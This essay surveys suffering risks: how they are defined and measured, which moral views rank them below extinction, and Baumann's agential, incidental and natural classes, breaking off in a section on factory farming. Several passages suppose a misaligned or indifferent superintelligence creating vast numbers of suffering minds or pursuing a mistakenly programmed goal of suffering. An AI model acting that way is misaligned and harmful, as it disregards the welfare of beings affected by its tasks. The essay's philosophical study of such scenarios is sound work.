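# Agential, Incidental and Natural Suffering Risks

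## What a suffering risk is and when it is worse than extinction

A suffering risk (s-risk) is the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Brian Tomasik, who writes on the ethics of reducing suffering, discussed such outcomes in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* in 2013. A few years later, the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, made them its main subject. Researchers in and around the institute sort s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an agential s-risk, some agent intends the suffering. In an incidental s-risk, it is a side effect of pursuing something else. In a natural s-risk, it arises without any powerful agent causing it. Two more basic questions are how much suffering it takes to make an s-risk and whether an s-risk is always worse than human extinction, the disaster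 that has dominated writing about the far future.

Many s-risk scenarios depend on a few hypothetical technologies. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its designers intended. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, such as an emulation of a human brain. It may have experiences, though philosophers disagree about whether software could suffer at all. An s-risk does not require any of these technologies. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) gives the example of a civilisation that spreads wild animals, and their suffering, to other planets.

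The word "astronomical" is close to literal. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If only one in a hundred trillion of the minds around one star lived in torment, that would still be 100 billion minds.

### Bostrom's grid and its empty column

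Definitions of suffering risks usually start from a grid that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for comparing risks. The version in *Existential Risks* (2002) had six cells and classified risks by scope, meaning how many people a risk affects (personal, local or global), and intensity, meaning how badly it affects each of them (endurable or terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom called the global and terminal risks existential risks (x-risks), which would annihilate intelligent life that originates on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

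Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) has a larger version of the grid, with a finer scale on both axes. It calls the second axis severity and replaces "terminal" with "crushing", which covers death and any permanent, drastic loss of quality of life.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing | (Hellish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Cosmic) | | | | |
| Pan-generational | One beetle species lost | Aging | Existential risk | |
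| Trans-generational | One Picasso destroyed | Cultural heritage destroyed | Dark age | |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny | |
| Local | One extra car in traffic | Recession in one country | Genocide | |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash | |

Bostrom himself put the brackets around "cosmic" and "hellish" and left the blanks. In a footnote, he grants that on some theories of value a being can be in a state much worse than death, and he mentions horrible incurable diseases, but he does not develop the point there. The blank column fits the paper's simplifying assumption that lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up across people. On that assumption, the great loss is of lives that would have been good. But Bostrom does not claim that extinction is the worst possible outcome.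 In the same paper, he allows that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

Sotala and Gloor filled in the column with extended torture followed by death at the personal level and a "global hellscape" at the global level. They argue by analogy from the individual to the civilisation. In one survey of hospital patients with severe illness, a majority rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that the patients were judging these conditions in advance, but in countries that permit voluntary euthanasia, some people living with such conditions do choose to die. This evidence shows only that an individual life can be worse than death. Extending the claim to a world full of lives requires a mechanism that could put a whole population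 in such a state, and the three classes of s-risk are attempts to supply one.

Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk on behalf of the Foundational Research Institute, went further and placed s-risks at the extreme of both axes, hellish in severity and cosmic in scope. The talk's subtitle therefore calls them "the worst existential risks", though Daniel qualified this claim in the talk for reasons discussed below.

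### How much suffering is astronomical

Two definitions of an s-risk are in use. Sotala and Gloor define it as a risk of severe suffering of astronomical extent, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". David Althaus and Lukas Gloor at first made the same comparison with Earth's history in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that set out the case for working on s-risks. By August 2019, when they last edited the essay, they had redefined an s-risk as the risk of an event that causes suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to the future suffering they expect and that people can influence. Baumann's FAQ now includes both wordings.

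An event can be an s-risk by the historical yardstick but not by the relative one, or the reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that Earth's history so far contains 10^20 units of suffering, that humanity is going to settle many galaxies, and that the expected future suffering within anyone's influence is 10^30 units. An event that adds 10^24 units is ten thousand times the historical total, so it is an s-risk by the historical yardstick. It adds only a millionth to the expected future suffering, so it probably isn't one by the relative yardstick. Now suppose that humanity never leaves Earth and the expected figure is 10^18. An event that adds another 10^18 units doubles the future suffering within anyone's influence but equals only one per cent of the historical total.

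The relative definition is more useful for deciding what to work on because it directs attention to the bulk of the suffering that a decision could change. But under this definition, whether something counts as an s-risk depends on a forecast, so two people could agree about every detail of an event and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk. The historical definition avoids this problem and is easier to use for classifying events.

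In the forum thread *question about terminology for lesser x risks and s risks*, a researcher who had worked on reducing s-risks used the term more narrowly, only for astronomical suffering great enough to make the value of the future negative, while admitting to still having no perfectly clear definition. This usage makes every s-risk worse than an empty future by definition, so it settles the comparison with extinction without argument.

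Factory farming is the standard test case. According to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and was killing about 70 billion a year by 2020. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that this accounts for a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. It still fails the historical scale condition, because a fraction of a total cannot vastly exceed the total. Continuing it for a few more centuries would not bring it close to the numbers that s-risk researchers have in mind. One star might support a population of 10^25 animals, and killing that many at the 2020 rate would take about 140 trillion years. Baumann (2017) therefore calls factory farming "structurally similar" to an s-risk but smaller in scale, and Daniel describes s-risks as roughly as severe as factory farming but larger in scope.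 Under the relative definition, the answer is less clear, because if humanity stays on one planet, the farming of the next few centuries could be a large share of the future suffering that anyone can influence.

Rozas (2023), in a *Review of the book* *Avoiding the Worst* (Baumann, 2022), takes the exclusion of factory farming as a sign that the definition of an s-risk is too restrictive. Nobody can say exactly when a future becomes an s-risk, and Rozas would rather use the term for any future that may cause substantial suffering. This vagueness is a real defect, but the broader definition would no longer distinguish s-risks from the many ordinary disasters that involve substantial suffering.

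Rozas also objects to counting total suffering. In Rozas's example, people spread through the universe and all have wonderful lives, except that each feels a very mild unpleasant sensation for some minutes. With enough people, the total suffering is astronomical, and Rozas concludes that Baumann would have to call this future a very serious s-risk. The usual definitions exclude this example because they require suffering to be "severe", and minutes of mild discomfort are not severe however many people feel them. But this requirement does not help with a universe full of moderately bad lives. Rozas suggests looking instead at average well-being or at the number of lives in which the bad outweighs the good, but these alternatives also have awkward implications, as Rozas acknowledges.

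### Three types of outcome

The size of the suffering alone doesn't determine how it compares with whatever else the future contains. To make that comparison, Sotala and Gloor use a very simple calculus that scores a predominantly happy life as +1, never existing as 0, and a predominantly unhappy life as −1. They use it to distinguish three types of outcome.

In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population at some point in time suffers hellishly, and the population is so large that this fraction's suffering far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live. Some invented populations show how these outcomes differ.

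| World | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Everyone who ever lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 happy, 60 unhappy | 700 happy, 300 unhappy | 9,000 happy, 1,000 unhappy | 9,740 happy, 1,360 unhappy |
| B | 40 happy, 60 unhappy | 400 happy, 600 unhappy | 4,000 happy, 6,000 unhappy | 4,440 happy, 6,660 unhappy |
| C | 99 happy, 1 unhappy | 99 happy, 1 unhappy | 99 happy, 1 unhappy | 297 happy, 3 unhappy |

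World A starts as a net suffering outcome, with a score of −20 in its first generation, but ends at +8,380 overall. Someone looking only at the first generation would say that it would have been better had nobody existed, and someone who knew the whole history might accept that generation as the price of the later ones. World B never improves. Its final score is −2,220, so it is both a net and a pan-generational net suffering outcome. (The second always brings the first with it here: if the sum over all generations is negative, at least one generation must be negative.)

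World C is neither. If its unhappy one per cent lived in hellish conditions and every number were multiplied by 10^30, it would become an astronomical suffering outcome, but its balance would still be 99 to 1, because scale and balance are independent. Worlds A and B have a bad balance but involve only thousands of people at the size given here, and a bad balance amounts to an s-risk only when the population is vast.

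The calculus ignores how severe suffering is, so a life of mild but persistent misery and a life of continuous torture both score −1. Anyone who thinks the life of torture is a thousand times worse could judge World C, with its tortured minority, to be the worst of the three.

### Why not every s-risk is an existential risk

Althaus and Gloor give an example similar to World C, in which an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. This is an s-risk because the number of miserable lives is astronomical. It is not an x-risk, because humanity has not gone extinct and its potential is largely intact, with happy beings outnumbering unhappy ones ten billion to one. That potential has shrunk only in the weak sense that the unhappy beings could have been happy too. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, agrees that mixed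 futures like this count as s-risks if they contain vast severe suffering.

Baumann arranges the possibilities in a two-by-two table.

| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| X-risk | Uncontrolled AI | Empty universe |
| Not an x-risk | Suffering subroutines | Utopian future |

Suffering subroutines are processes that can suffer and that run as part of a larger computation. A thriving civilisation might run huge numbers of them without noticing or caring, so they are in the row for futures where humanity keeps its potential. "Uncontrolled AI" belongs in its cell only if we assume that the AI creates minds that suffer. An AI that killed everybody and then filled space with lifeless machinery would be classed with the empty universe.

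Not everybody accepts the lower left cell. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, treats s-risks as a kind of existential risk under Bostrom's original definition, because they threaten to curtail the potential of intelligent life. The disagreement is about the word "potential". Baumann notes that if a future must be free of severe suffering to fulfil humanity's potential, then every s-risk is an x-risk. Daniel gives the example of a universe that is one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Anyone who calls that the full potential of Earth-originating life has to believe that the happiness outweighs the suffering. Whether s-risks count as x-risks therefore depends on a moral judgment, as does the claim that they are the worst x-risks.

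### Which values rank which outcomes below extinction

The judgment can be put as a number. Althaus and Gloor call it the normative exchange rate: how much happiness it takes, according to a person's values, to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Write *H* for the happiness in a future, *S* for the suffering and *k* for the exchange rate. Setting aside the harm to people who are alive when extinction happens, and counting an empty future as zero, the value of the future is

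*V* = *H* − *kS*,

and it is worse than extinction when *k* is greater than *H*/*S*. In Daniel's universe *H*/*S* is 3, so anyone who gives suffering more than three times the weight of happiness should prefer an empty universe. In Althaus and Gloor's example, if every being counts as one unit, the threshold is ten billion. A person could care a thousand times more about suffering than about happiness and still be glad that this second future exists.

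The same comparison applies to reducing the risk of extinction. Althaus and Gloor liken lowering that risk to buying lottery tickets over all possible futures. They write that this is good by a person's own values only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than that person's exchange rate. If the expected ratio is 100 to 1, someone whose rate is 10 should favor lowering the risk, and someone whose rate is 1,000 should not. People can therefore disagree about reducing extinction risk because they have different values, different expectations, or both.

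Classical utilitarians set *k* at 1. For them, 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad, and an uncolonised universe is an enormous waste. Sotala and Gloor infer that classical utilitarians would want to avoid astronomical and net suffering outcomes but could accept them if they were unavoidable in creating even more happiness. They would reject a pan-generational net suffering outcome under all circumstances. On this view, World B is worse than extinction, and Worlds A and C are better. Many other theories that add up goods and bads, including those that value satisfied preferences or human flourishing, reach roughly the same conclusions, although a hellscape would also destroy most of what they value besides pleasure.

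On suffering-focused views, much less suffering is enough to make a future worse than extinction, though their defenders give different reasons. Some use a high exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Others hold that no amount of happiness can counterbalance torture-level suffering, so no finite *k* describes their position, and any future with enough of this suffering is worse than none. Philosophers call this lexical priority. It implies that the 10^35 happy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example do not offset the 10^25 unhappy ones, if those suffer badly enough. Another group, with roots in Epicurean and Buddhist thought, regards happiness as the absence of suffering. On this view, an empty universe lacks nothing.

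A more moderate view, which DiGiovanni calls the Asymmetry, leads to a similar ranking. It holds that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a life with more happiness than suffering is at best neutral. Someone who holds this view can still think it terrible for people now alive to die, and can care as much about their joys as about their pains. But they would not think that 10^35 future happy lives could do anything to offset 10^25 miserable ones. A well-known technical difficulty, which Sotala and Gloor mention, is that theorists have found it remarkably hard to formulate the claim that adding happy people is neutral without reaching unacceptable conclusions elsewhere.

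Both sides' rankings have implications that are hard to accept. A classical utilitarian has to accept that the existence of 10^25 beings in torment can be justified by other beings' happiness. A strict suffering-minimiser who also counts trivial pains has to accept that Rozas's universe of wonderful lives with a few minutes of mild discomfort is worse than no universe. Giving priority only to extreme suffering avoids the second conclusion, but it requires deciding where extreme suffering begins.

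Rights-based theories fit the scheme less well because they do not add up lives. Sotala and Gloor suggest that s-risks would be wrong under these theories if people or animals have a right not to suffer needlessly, or if the suffering violates another right, as when a mind has no meaningful option of escape. This gives a reason to prevent such outcomes but does not establish whether they are worse than extinction.

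### Trade-offs between disasters

Even a firm ranking of risks by how bad they are does not determine which to work on first. That also depends on how probable each risk is, how much anyone can do about it and how many people are already trying. Daniel sets out the tempting argument that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, that s-risks are the worst risks, and that preventing them must therefore come first. The first premise is false for nearly any set of values because it leaves out these other factors.

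A measure that reduces the risk of extinction may do little to reduce suffering risks, and vice versa. Daniel says that a disaster shelter might save humanity from extinction but, to a first approximation, wouldn't change how the future goes if humans survive. Althaus and Gloor are more concerned about shelters, because a civilisation that has to rebuild might end up with worse values and worse arms races than the present one. Daniel also imagines a guarantee that any superintelligent AI shuts down after 1,000 years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would rule out suffering that lasts for aeons. Sotala and Gloor suggest that people with different values look for measures that lower one risk without raising the other, and work on those together.

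One argument for prioritising survival appeals to moral uncertainty. Extinction is final, whereas a surviving humanity could keep reflecting and might discover that its priorities were wrong. DiGiovanni replies that this argument does not favour survival over preventing s-risks, because in futures with s-risks, people with ordinary human values also tend to have lost control. A misaligned AI may have disempowered everybody, or settlers may have spread too far apart to coordinate. The reply is weaker for cases like the lower left cell of Baumann's table, in which humans remain in charge and could in principle change their minds.

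While these comparisons weigh outcomes, Knutsson asks what it is permissible to risk on other people's behalf, drawing on the ethics of risk rather than on a general theory such as utilitarianism. There is a moral reason against imposing a risk on somebody even if no harm results. That reason is stronger when the possible harm is great, when the person has not consented, when somebody else stands to gain, and when the gain is a "pure benefit", meaning one that does not reduce anything bad. Knutsson gives the example of a driver who speeds to hospital with a badly injured passenger, slightly endangering pedestrians. That seems right if it spares the passenger chronic pain, but driving the same way to make somebody's pleasure more intense seems indefensible.

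Knutsson distinguishes three things that might make extinction bad. The first is that people die, and perhaps suffer while dying. Knutsson calls these personal disasters and treats them like deaths in any other catastrophe. Ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because there are more of them, and the end of the species adds no separate concern. The second is that future good lives never come about, which Knutsson does not consider a disaster or a risk at all, since a lifeless planet is not in trouble. The third is the loss of any value a species or culture has as such. Knutsson doubts that this value exists and asks how much extreme suffering anybody would be entitled to risk for it.

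Settling space for the sake of future happiness has nearly all the features that make a risk hard to justify. The possible harm is extreme, and the people exposed to it cannot consent. The victims of a terrible future would not have benefited from a good one either, because the two futures would contain different individuals. Knutsson concludes that measures to prevent extinction or bring about a flourishing future should generally be limited to those that also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least do not increase it. These include preventing the most dangerous conflicts and helping the victims of present wars of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences, which relieves suffering now and may make such wars less rewarding later.

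The argument depends heavily on treating a good life as purely a benefit to whoever lives it, and on the idea that failing to create someone wrongs nobody. It does not require that happiness has no positive value, although Knutsson doubts that it has any. A classical utilitarian would reject the contrast between preventing harm and providing benefit. People who accept the contrast face an awkward consequence for ordinary procreation, because every birth also exposes someone to serious harm without consent. Knutsson accepts much of this, and considers not creating new beings an exceptionally effective way to spare them personal disasters.

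## The three classes and the test that separates them

The names "incidental", "agential" and "natural" come from Tobias Baumann, who published the full set in December 2018. By then, other writers had described most of the scenarios these names cover, and some had begun to sort them by motive.

### How the classification took shape

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) lists ways in which settling space could multiply suffering. People might spread wild animals to other planets, run simulations whose inhabitants can feel, or use suffering subroutines in very large computations. A last entry, "black swans", covers possibilities nobody has thought of yet. Tomasik expanded the essay in 2012 and 2013 and last updated it in 2019. The list is organized by scenario, not by whether anyone wants the suffering. In hindsight, the three specific entries all describe side effects.

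Althaus and Gloor brought in motive with their Center on Long-Term Risk essay of September 2016. They expected a misaligned AI to be indifferent to suffering, and so to create suffering minds whenever this served its goals even slightly. They set this apart from suffering that somebody brings about "for strategic reasons", as when one side in a conflict extorts a more compassionate side by threatening to cause it. They named neither kind, although a footnote mentions the "incidental creation" of suffering. (These phrases are in the text as they last edited it in August 2019, and may not all date from 2016.)

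In the 2017 talk, Daniel addressed the objection that a universe full of suffering is too specific an outcome to happen unless somebody wants it. Daniel agreed that such evil intent is unlikely but described two other routes, accident and conflict. People might accidentally create "voiceless" digital minds that suffer and cannot tell anyone. A paperclip maximiser, the standard example of a superintelligence with a pointless goal, might run simulations of suffering minds because they help it make paperclips. In a conflict, agents competing for the same resources might use tactics that cause suffering even though all of them would rather avoid it.

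Baumann (2017) names two classes in an introduction to s-risks. In incidental s-risks, an efficient solution to a problem happens to involve a lot of suffering. In agential s-risks, someone sets out to do harm, from sadism or during a conflict. This class combines two of Daniel's routes, evil intent and conflict. The introduction came out on 15 August 2017, but the online text now links to articles from later years, so it has changed since. Baumann's FAQ from 2017 quotes the sentence containing "incidental", so that term dates from 2017 at the latest, but "agential" could be a later addition.

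"Natural" is the latest of the three names. None of these earlier texts uses it for a class of s-risk, and neither does Sotala and Gloor's December 2017 division, which is based on what a superintelligence could cause or prevent. The name seems to have first appeared in Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018). Baumann revised that article in 2022, but the original version probably already included the natural class. A bibliography that dates the typology to 21 December 2018 has a machine-written abstract with all three classes. The abstract also mentions a division between action and omission that is missing from the 2022 text, which suggests that the abstract describes the older version.

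The earlier divisions line up with the final classes roughly as follows.

| Text | Incidental | Agential | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of scenarios, 2011 | Wild animals on new planets, simulations, subroutines | | |
| Essay, 2016 | Indifference | Strategic reasons | |
| Talk, 2017 | Accident | Evil intent, most of conflict | |
| Introduction, 2017 | Incidental | Agential | |
| Typology, 2018 | Incidental | Agential | Natural |

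The last column is blank where a source didn't treat suffering that no agent causes as a kind of s-risk in its own right. Earlier writers did discuss suffering in nature. Tomasik considered wild animals that might already live on other planets, mainly to ask whether humans would ever rescue them. Althaus and Gloor cited wild-animal suffering on Earth as a precedent for what an indifferent AI might do.

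### Two questions

Baumann defines the classes in prose, with examples, and DiGiovanni gives a one-sentence definition of each. Both sets of definitions reduce to a test of two questions:

1. Does a powerful agent's action bring the suffering about? If not, the s-risk is natural.
2. If so, does that agent aim at the suffering? If it does, the s-risk is agential. If it doesn't, the s-risk is incidental.

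An agent can aim at suffering as an end, for its own sake, or as a means to something else it wants. Suffering that an agent causes without aiming at it is a side effect, even if the agent knows it will happen. One way to tell whether an agent is aiming at suffering is to imagine that the plan goes ahead but the victims don't suffer, and ask whether the agent would think something had gone wrong.

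| Role of the suffering | Small-scale example | If the victim did not suffer | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | A sadist torments a prisoner | The sadist has missed the point of the exercise | Agential |
| Means | An interrogator torments a prisoner to get a password | The prisoner has no reason to talk | Agential |
| Side effect | A farmer cages hens to produce cheap eggs | The eggs are just as cheap | Incidental |
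| No powerful agent acts | A hen in the wild starves | There is no plan to spoil | Natural |

None of these examples is an s-risk, since each involves only a handful of victims. The test classifies suffering by its cause, but an s-risk must also involve suffering on an astronomical scale.

Punishment shows how similar suffering as an end and suffering as a means can look in practice. One judge may impose a harsh sentence to deter other people, using the prisoner's suffering as a means, while another wants the suffering as an end because he believes the prisoner deserves it, whatever good it does. The suffering is agential in both cases, and a single judge may have both reasons. But if harsh sentences turned out to deter nobody, only the first judge would have a reason to stop imposing them.

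Agents in several states of mind can cause incidental suffering. According to Baumann, they are either indifferent to the suffering or would prefer in theory to avoid it but won't make the sacrifices this would take. Daniel's voiceless minds scenario adds people who don't know that they are causing any suffering. Daniel's word for the incidental route is "accident", which fits these people but fits the paperclip maximiser badly, because a superintelligence that creates suffering minds to improve its factories might understand exactly what it is doing. That suffering would still be incidental, because the term describes the role suffering plays in the agent's plan, whether or not the agent foresaw it.

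### Greta and Matt

Daniel opened the talk with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta is an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer. She refuses to serve as the virtual butler who runs her owner's smart home. Matt, whose job is to make uploads comply, speeds up time for her so that she goes through many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

Daniel describes this as severe suffering "caused by an agent without evil intent", since Matt does not value Greta's suffering for itself and only wants her to obey. It is agential by the two-question test because Matt's action causes the suffering and his plan depends on it. He chooses solitary confinement because he expects Greta to find it unbearable. If she enjoyed the solitude, he would have to choose something she hated instead. The two descriptions are compatible because evil intent in Daniel's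 sense means wanting suffering as an end, while the agential class also includes wanting it as a means.

Baumann's wording does not quite settle the case. It says that incidental s-risks come about "without anyone actively trying to cause suffering per se", and Matt isn't trying to cause suffering per se. He would presumably have accepted an equally quick, painless way to make Greta obey. He sounds a lot like Baumann's reluctant agents, who would prefer an alternative without suffering but will not make sacrifices for it. Read literally, the definition of the incidental class therefore covers Greta too.

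The best reason to call the case agential is that Baumann's typology lists among agential s-risks threats to deliberately bring about the worst outcomes unless the other side gives way. People who make such threats need not want suffering per se any more than Matt does. DiGiovanni is more explicit and discusses AIs that create suffering as "either an intrinsic or instrumental goal" under the agential heading. A strict reading of "per se" would move threats and other instrumental uses of suffering into the incidental class, leaving only suffering caused by sadism, hatred or revenge in the agential class.

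An s-risk is agential if at least one agent intentionally brings the suffering about, even if others involved don't intend it. Suppose the company selling virtual butlers gives Matt a quota and never asks how he meets it. The company doesn't aim at anyone's suffering, but Matt does, so the risk is agential. The same reasoning applies if programmers mistakenly build an AI that has the goal of increasing suffering. The AI intends the suffering even though the programmers don't, so DiGiovanni treats such errors as a source of agential s-risks.

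Daniel points out that the story isn't an s-risk, because Greta is only one mind. It would be one only if the same thing happened to an enormous population of uploads.

### When the suffering is useful

It is harder to tell a means from a side effect when the suffering helps achieve the goal. Both Baumann and Daniel consider AI systems that learn from something like pain, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate. Baumann reasons that the evolution of pain suggests learning may be more efficient with negative signals, and that sufficiently complex learners might suffer from them. He lists this as an incidental risk. That classification is right for a developer who sets a penalty in a training program to reduce errors and isn't thinking about anyone's feelings. The developer would not mind if the learner felt nothing, as long as it still made fewer errors.

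But suppose the developer believes that the learner feels pain, and makes the penalty more painful because pain keeps the learner from repeating its mistakes. Then the pain has the same function as Greta's confinement, and the case is agential under the test. So cases that Baumann groups together can belong to different classes, depending on what the developer believes and relies on. To classify a real training method, we would also need to know whether a signal can teach a mind without hurting it, and DiGiovanni considers it unclear how feasible it would be to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all.

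Baumann also lists research on sentient beings as incidental, but it divides in a similar way. A simulation that predicts how a population would vote can work without anyone in it being miserable. An experiment to find out how much torture a mind can take before it breaks requires suffering, even if the researcher takes no pleasure in it and only wants the data.

Violent entertainment fits less clearly in the incidental class. Baumann imagines future games or films whose characters are sentient, and cites gladiator fights and public executions as evidence that people enjoy violence. Players of present-day video games evidently don't need the characters to feel anything. If future players bought a game with sentient characters for its realism, but would have enjoyed it just as much with unfeeling ones, the suffering would be a side effect. But some spectators at an execution may have come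 to see a person suffer, and would be disappointed by a convincing dummy. The same simulation of gladiators could therefore involve incidental suffering with one audience and agential suffering with another.

The test applies to particular causes of suffering, and one institution can contain several. DiGiovanni argues that most of the suffering slaveholders caused was unintentional in the relevant sense, because they wanted cheap labour and gave no moral weight to the people who supplied it. The exception is corporal punishment, where the slaveholder intended the pain. Likewise, the suffering in a future economy that ran on the forced labour of digital minds could be mostly incidental, but agential wherever somebody punished the minds that resisted.

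War is another mixture, so the table of earlier divisions assigns only "most of" Daniel's conflict route to the agential class. A besieging army that starves a city to make it surrender uses hunger as a means. If the same army ruins the harvest by marching across the fields, the hunger that follows is a side effect.

### Where nature ends and agency begins

The word "powerful" in the test's opening question keeps the natural class from being nearly empty. Baumann defines natural suffering as suffering without any powerful agents involved, and the examples include predation, hunger, injuries and disease. Predation counts even though a fox that kills a hen is arguably an agent and certainly means to kill. Only agents that can shape events on a very large scale, such as a civilisation or a superintelligence, take a risk out of this class.

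The classification also depends on how the victims came to exist. Imagine two planets with identical wildlife and identical amounts of starvation. Life arose by itself on one, and human settlers introduced it to the other while terraforming the planet (making it habitable). Suffering of this kind across many planets of the first sort would be a natural s-risk. Baumann explicitly says that it would be an incidental s-risk if human civilisation spread it by terraforming. The animals suffer equally in both cases, but preventing the suffering would require persuading settlers in the incidental case and intervening in an ecosystem in the natural one.

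If a civilisation discovers suffering wildlife on other planets and leaves it alone, the risk is still natural, because the civilisation did not cause the suffering. Both Baumann and DiGiovanni accept this. Baumann admits that "risk" is an odd word for suffering that may already be going on, and uses it to mean the risk that people will not do what they could to reduce it. Many moral theories hold that letting something terrible happen can be as bad as causing it. The classification is compatible with that view because it sorts suffering by its cause and does not assign blame.

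Processes that behave somewhat like agents are harder to classify. Althaus and Gloor describe Darwinian evolution and misaligned AI in nearly the same terms, as optimisation processes without moral concern, but Baumann's classification puts them in different classes. Evolution has no plans, so the suffering it produces is natural, while an AI that plans how to reach its goals is an agent, and the suffering it causes along the way is incidental. Althaus and Gloor also mention an AI-based economy that has become decoupled from human interests. No single planner would run such an economy, but the firms or programs within it would still act on their own goals, so any resulting suffering would be incidental. If its parts were so simple that none of them counted as an agent, Baumann's definitions would allow the strange result that an entire industrial civilisation is classified as natural.

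### Two other uses of "agential"

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours draws the line between agential and incidental s-risks differently from Baumann. Its profile of s-risks credits the three classes to the Center for Reducing Suffering, which publishes Baumann's typology, but it counts powerful actors who feel "hatred or indifference" towards other groups as agential risks. Baumann treats hatred as agential but indifference as characteristic of the incidental class. The profile also counts harmful strategic interactions as agential, which broadly agrees with Baumann's treatment of conflict.

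The profile's version is hard to apply to its own examples. It lists factory farming as a precedent for incidental s-risks, but indifference to animals is a large part of why it exists. Baumann argues that most people don't approve of animal suffering as such but want tasty food, so technology and indifference were enough to cause it. If indifference also made a risk agential, factory farming would belong to both classes, and so would almost every other side effect that people knowingly accept.

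Distinguishing indifference from hatred is useful because they call for different remedies. Baumann notes that cultured meat could make animal farming obsolete. An indifferent consumer may well switch once cultured meat is as cheap and as good as farmed meat, without becoming any kinder. A lower price would not persuade someone who hated chickens and wanted them to suffer.

"Agential risk" also has an older, different meaning in the literature on human extinction. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) criticizes researchers for studying dangerous technologies in detail while largely ignoring the agents who might use them. Torres imagines two worlds. One has a peaceful, compassionate species and many technologies that could wipe it out, while the other has a warlike species and only one such technology. The warlike species is more likely to destroy itself, even though the peaceful world looks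 more dangerous if we consider only technology.

Torres's agential risks are agents that could cause an existential catastrophe, either on purpose ("terror") or by accident ("error"). They include superintelligence, individuals with a private grudge against the world, and ecoterrorists. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a later chapter on the same framework, sorts such agents by four possible goals, none of which is to make victims suffer. The goals are to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and to cause human extinction.

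A risk can be agential in Torres's sense without being agential in Baumann's. Somebody who killed every human being painlessly and at once would be an agential risk for Torres but would cause no s-risk of any class. Torres also counts a superintelligence as an agential risk if it destroys humanity without malice, because people are in its way. If that superintelligence also ran vast numbers of suffering simulations in the course of its work, Baumann would call the resulting suffering incidental.

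### Other ways to divide s-risks

Baumann offers three further divisions that don't depend on intent. One is between known s-risks, which people can already conceive of, and unknown ones, which people today can no more imagine than medieval scholars could have imagined the atomic bomb. Tomasik listed black swans as one scenario among several, whereas Baumann thinks unknown s-risks can occur in every class. There may be side effects that nobody anticipates, future agents may have unfamiliar reasons to cause harm, and the universe may already contain vast natural suffering that nobody has noticed. Baumann thinks the scenarios described so far might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, and therefore sketches many of them briefly rather than telling a vivid, detailed story that would make one scenario seem more representative than it is.

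Suffering risks can also be divided by victim into those affecting humans, nonhuman animals or artificial minds. Baumann's examples mostly concern animals and artificial minds because he thinks people are more likely to neglect risks to them. This division also cuts across the three classes, since an artificial mind could suffer as an unnoticed part of a computation or as the target of somebody's revenge.

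Baumann also separates s-risks that people can influence from those they cannot. An s-risk is influenceable if some action could in principle avert it, however hard that would be in practice. Because the universe is expanding, some regions are permanently out of reach, and Baumann calls any suffering there "lamentable but not worth our attention or effort". In a footnote, Baumann mentions a possible exception, since some theories of rational decision hold that a person's choice can matter even in these regions if the decisions of agents there are correlated with it.

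## Incidental risks, where suffering is a by-product

In the most plausible incidental s-risks, according to DiGiovanni, the agents control astronomical resources. Together with Baumann's definition of the class, this gives an argument with three premises:

1. An agent controls vast resources and uses them to pursue a goal.
2. The cheapest way to reach that goal makes some beings suffer.
3. The agent does not care about the suffering, or cares too little to pay for another method.

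If all three hold, the agent will use the cheap method, and it has the resources to do so on an astronomical scale.

The second and third premises depend on two amounts. Let *c* be the extra resources that a method without suffering requires, and *w* the most that the agent would give up to avoid the suffering. The agent causes the suffering whenever *c* is greater than *w*. For an indifferent agent, *w* is zero, so "even the slightest benefit" is reason enough, as Gloor put it in *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016). If the method without suffering requires fewer resources, *c* is negative, and even a completely callous agent will choose it. Much of the disagreement about incidental s-risks is about how large *c* is and whether it is positive.

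### Chickens and plantations

Factory farming meets the second and third premises, though on a single planet. People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. That was about 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Fishcount estimates that farms also killed 133 billion fish in 2022 (range 86 to 181 billion) and 630 billion crustaceans (range 310 to 950 billion).

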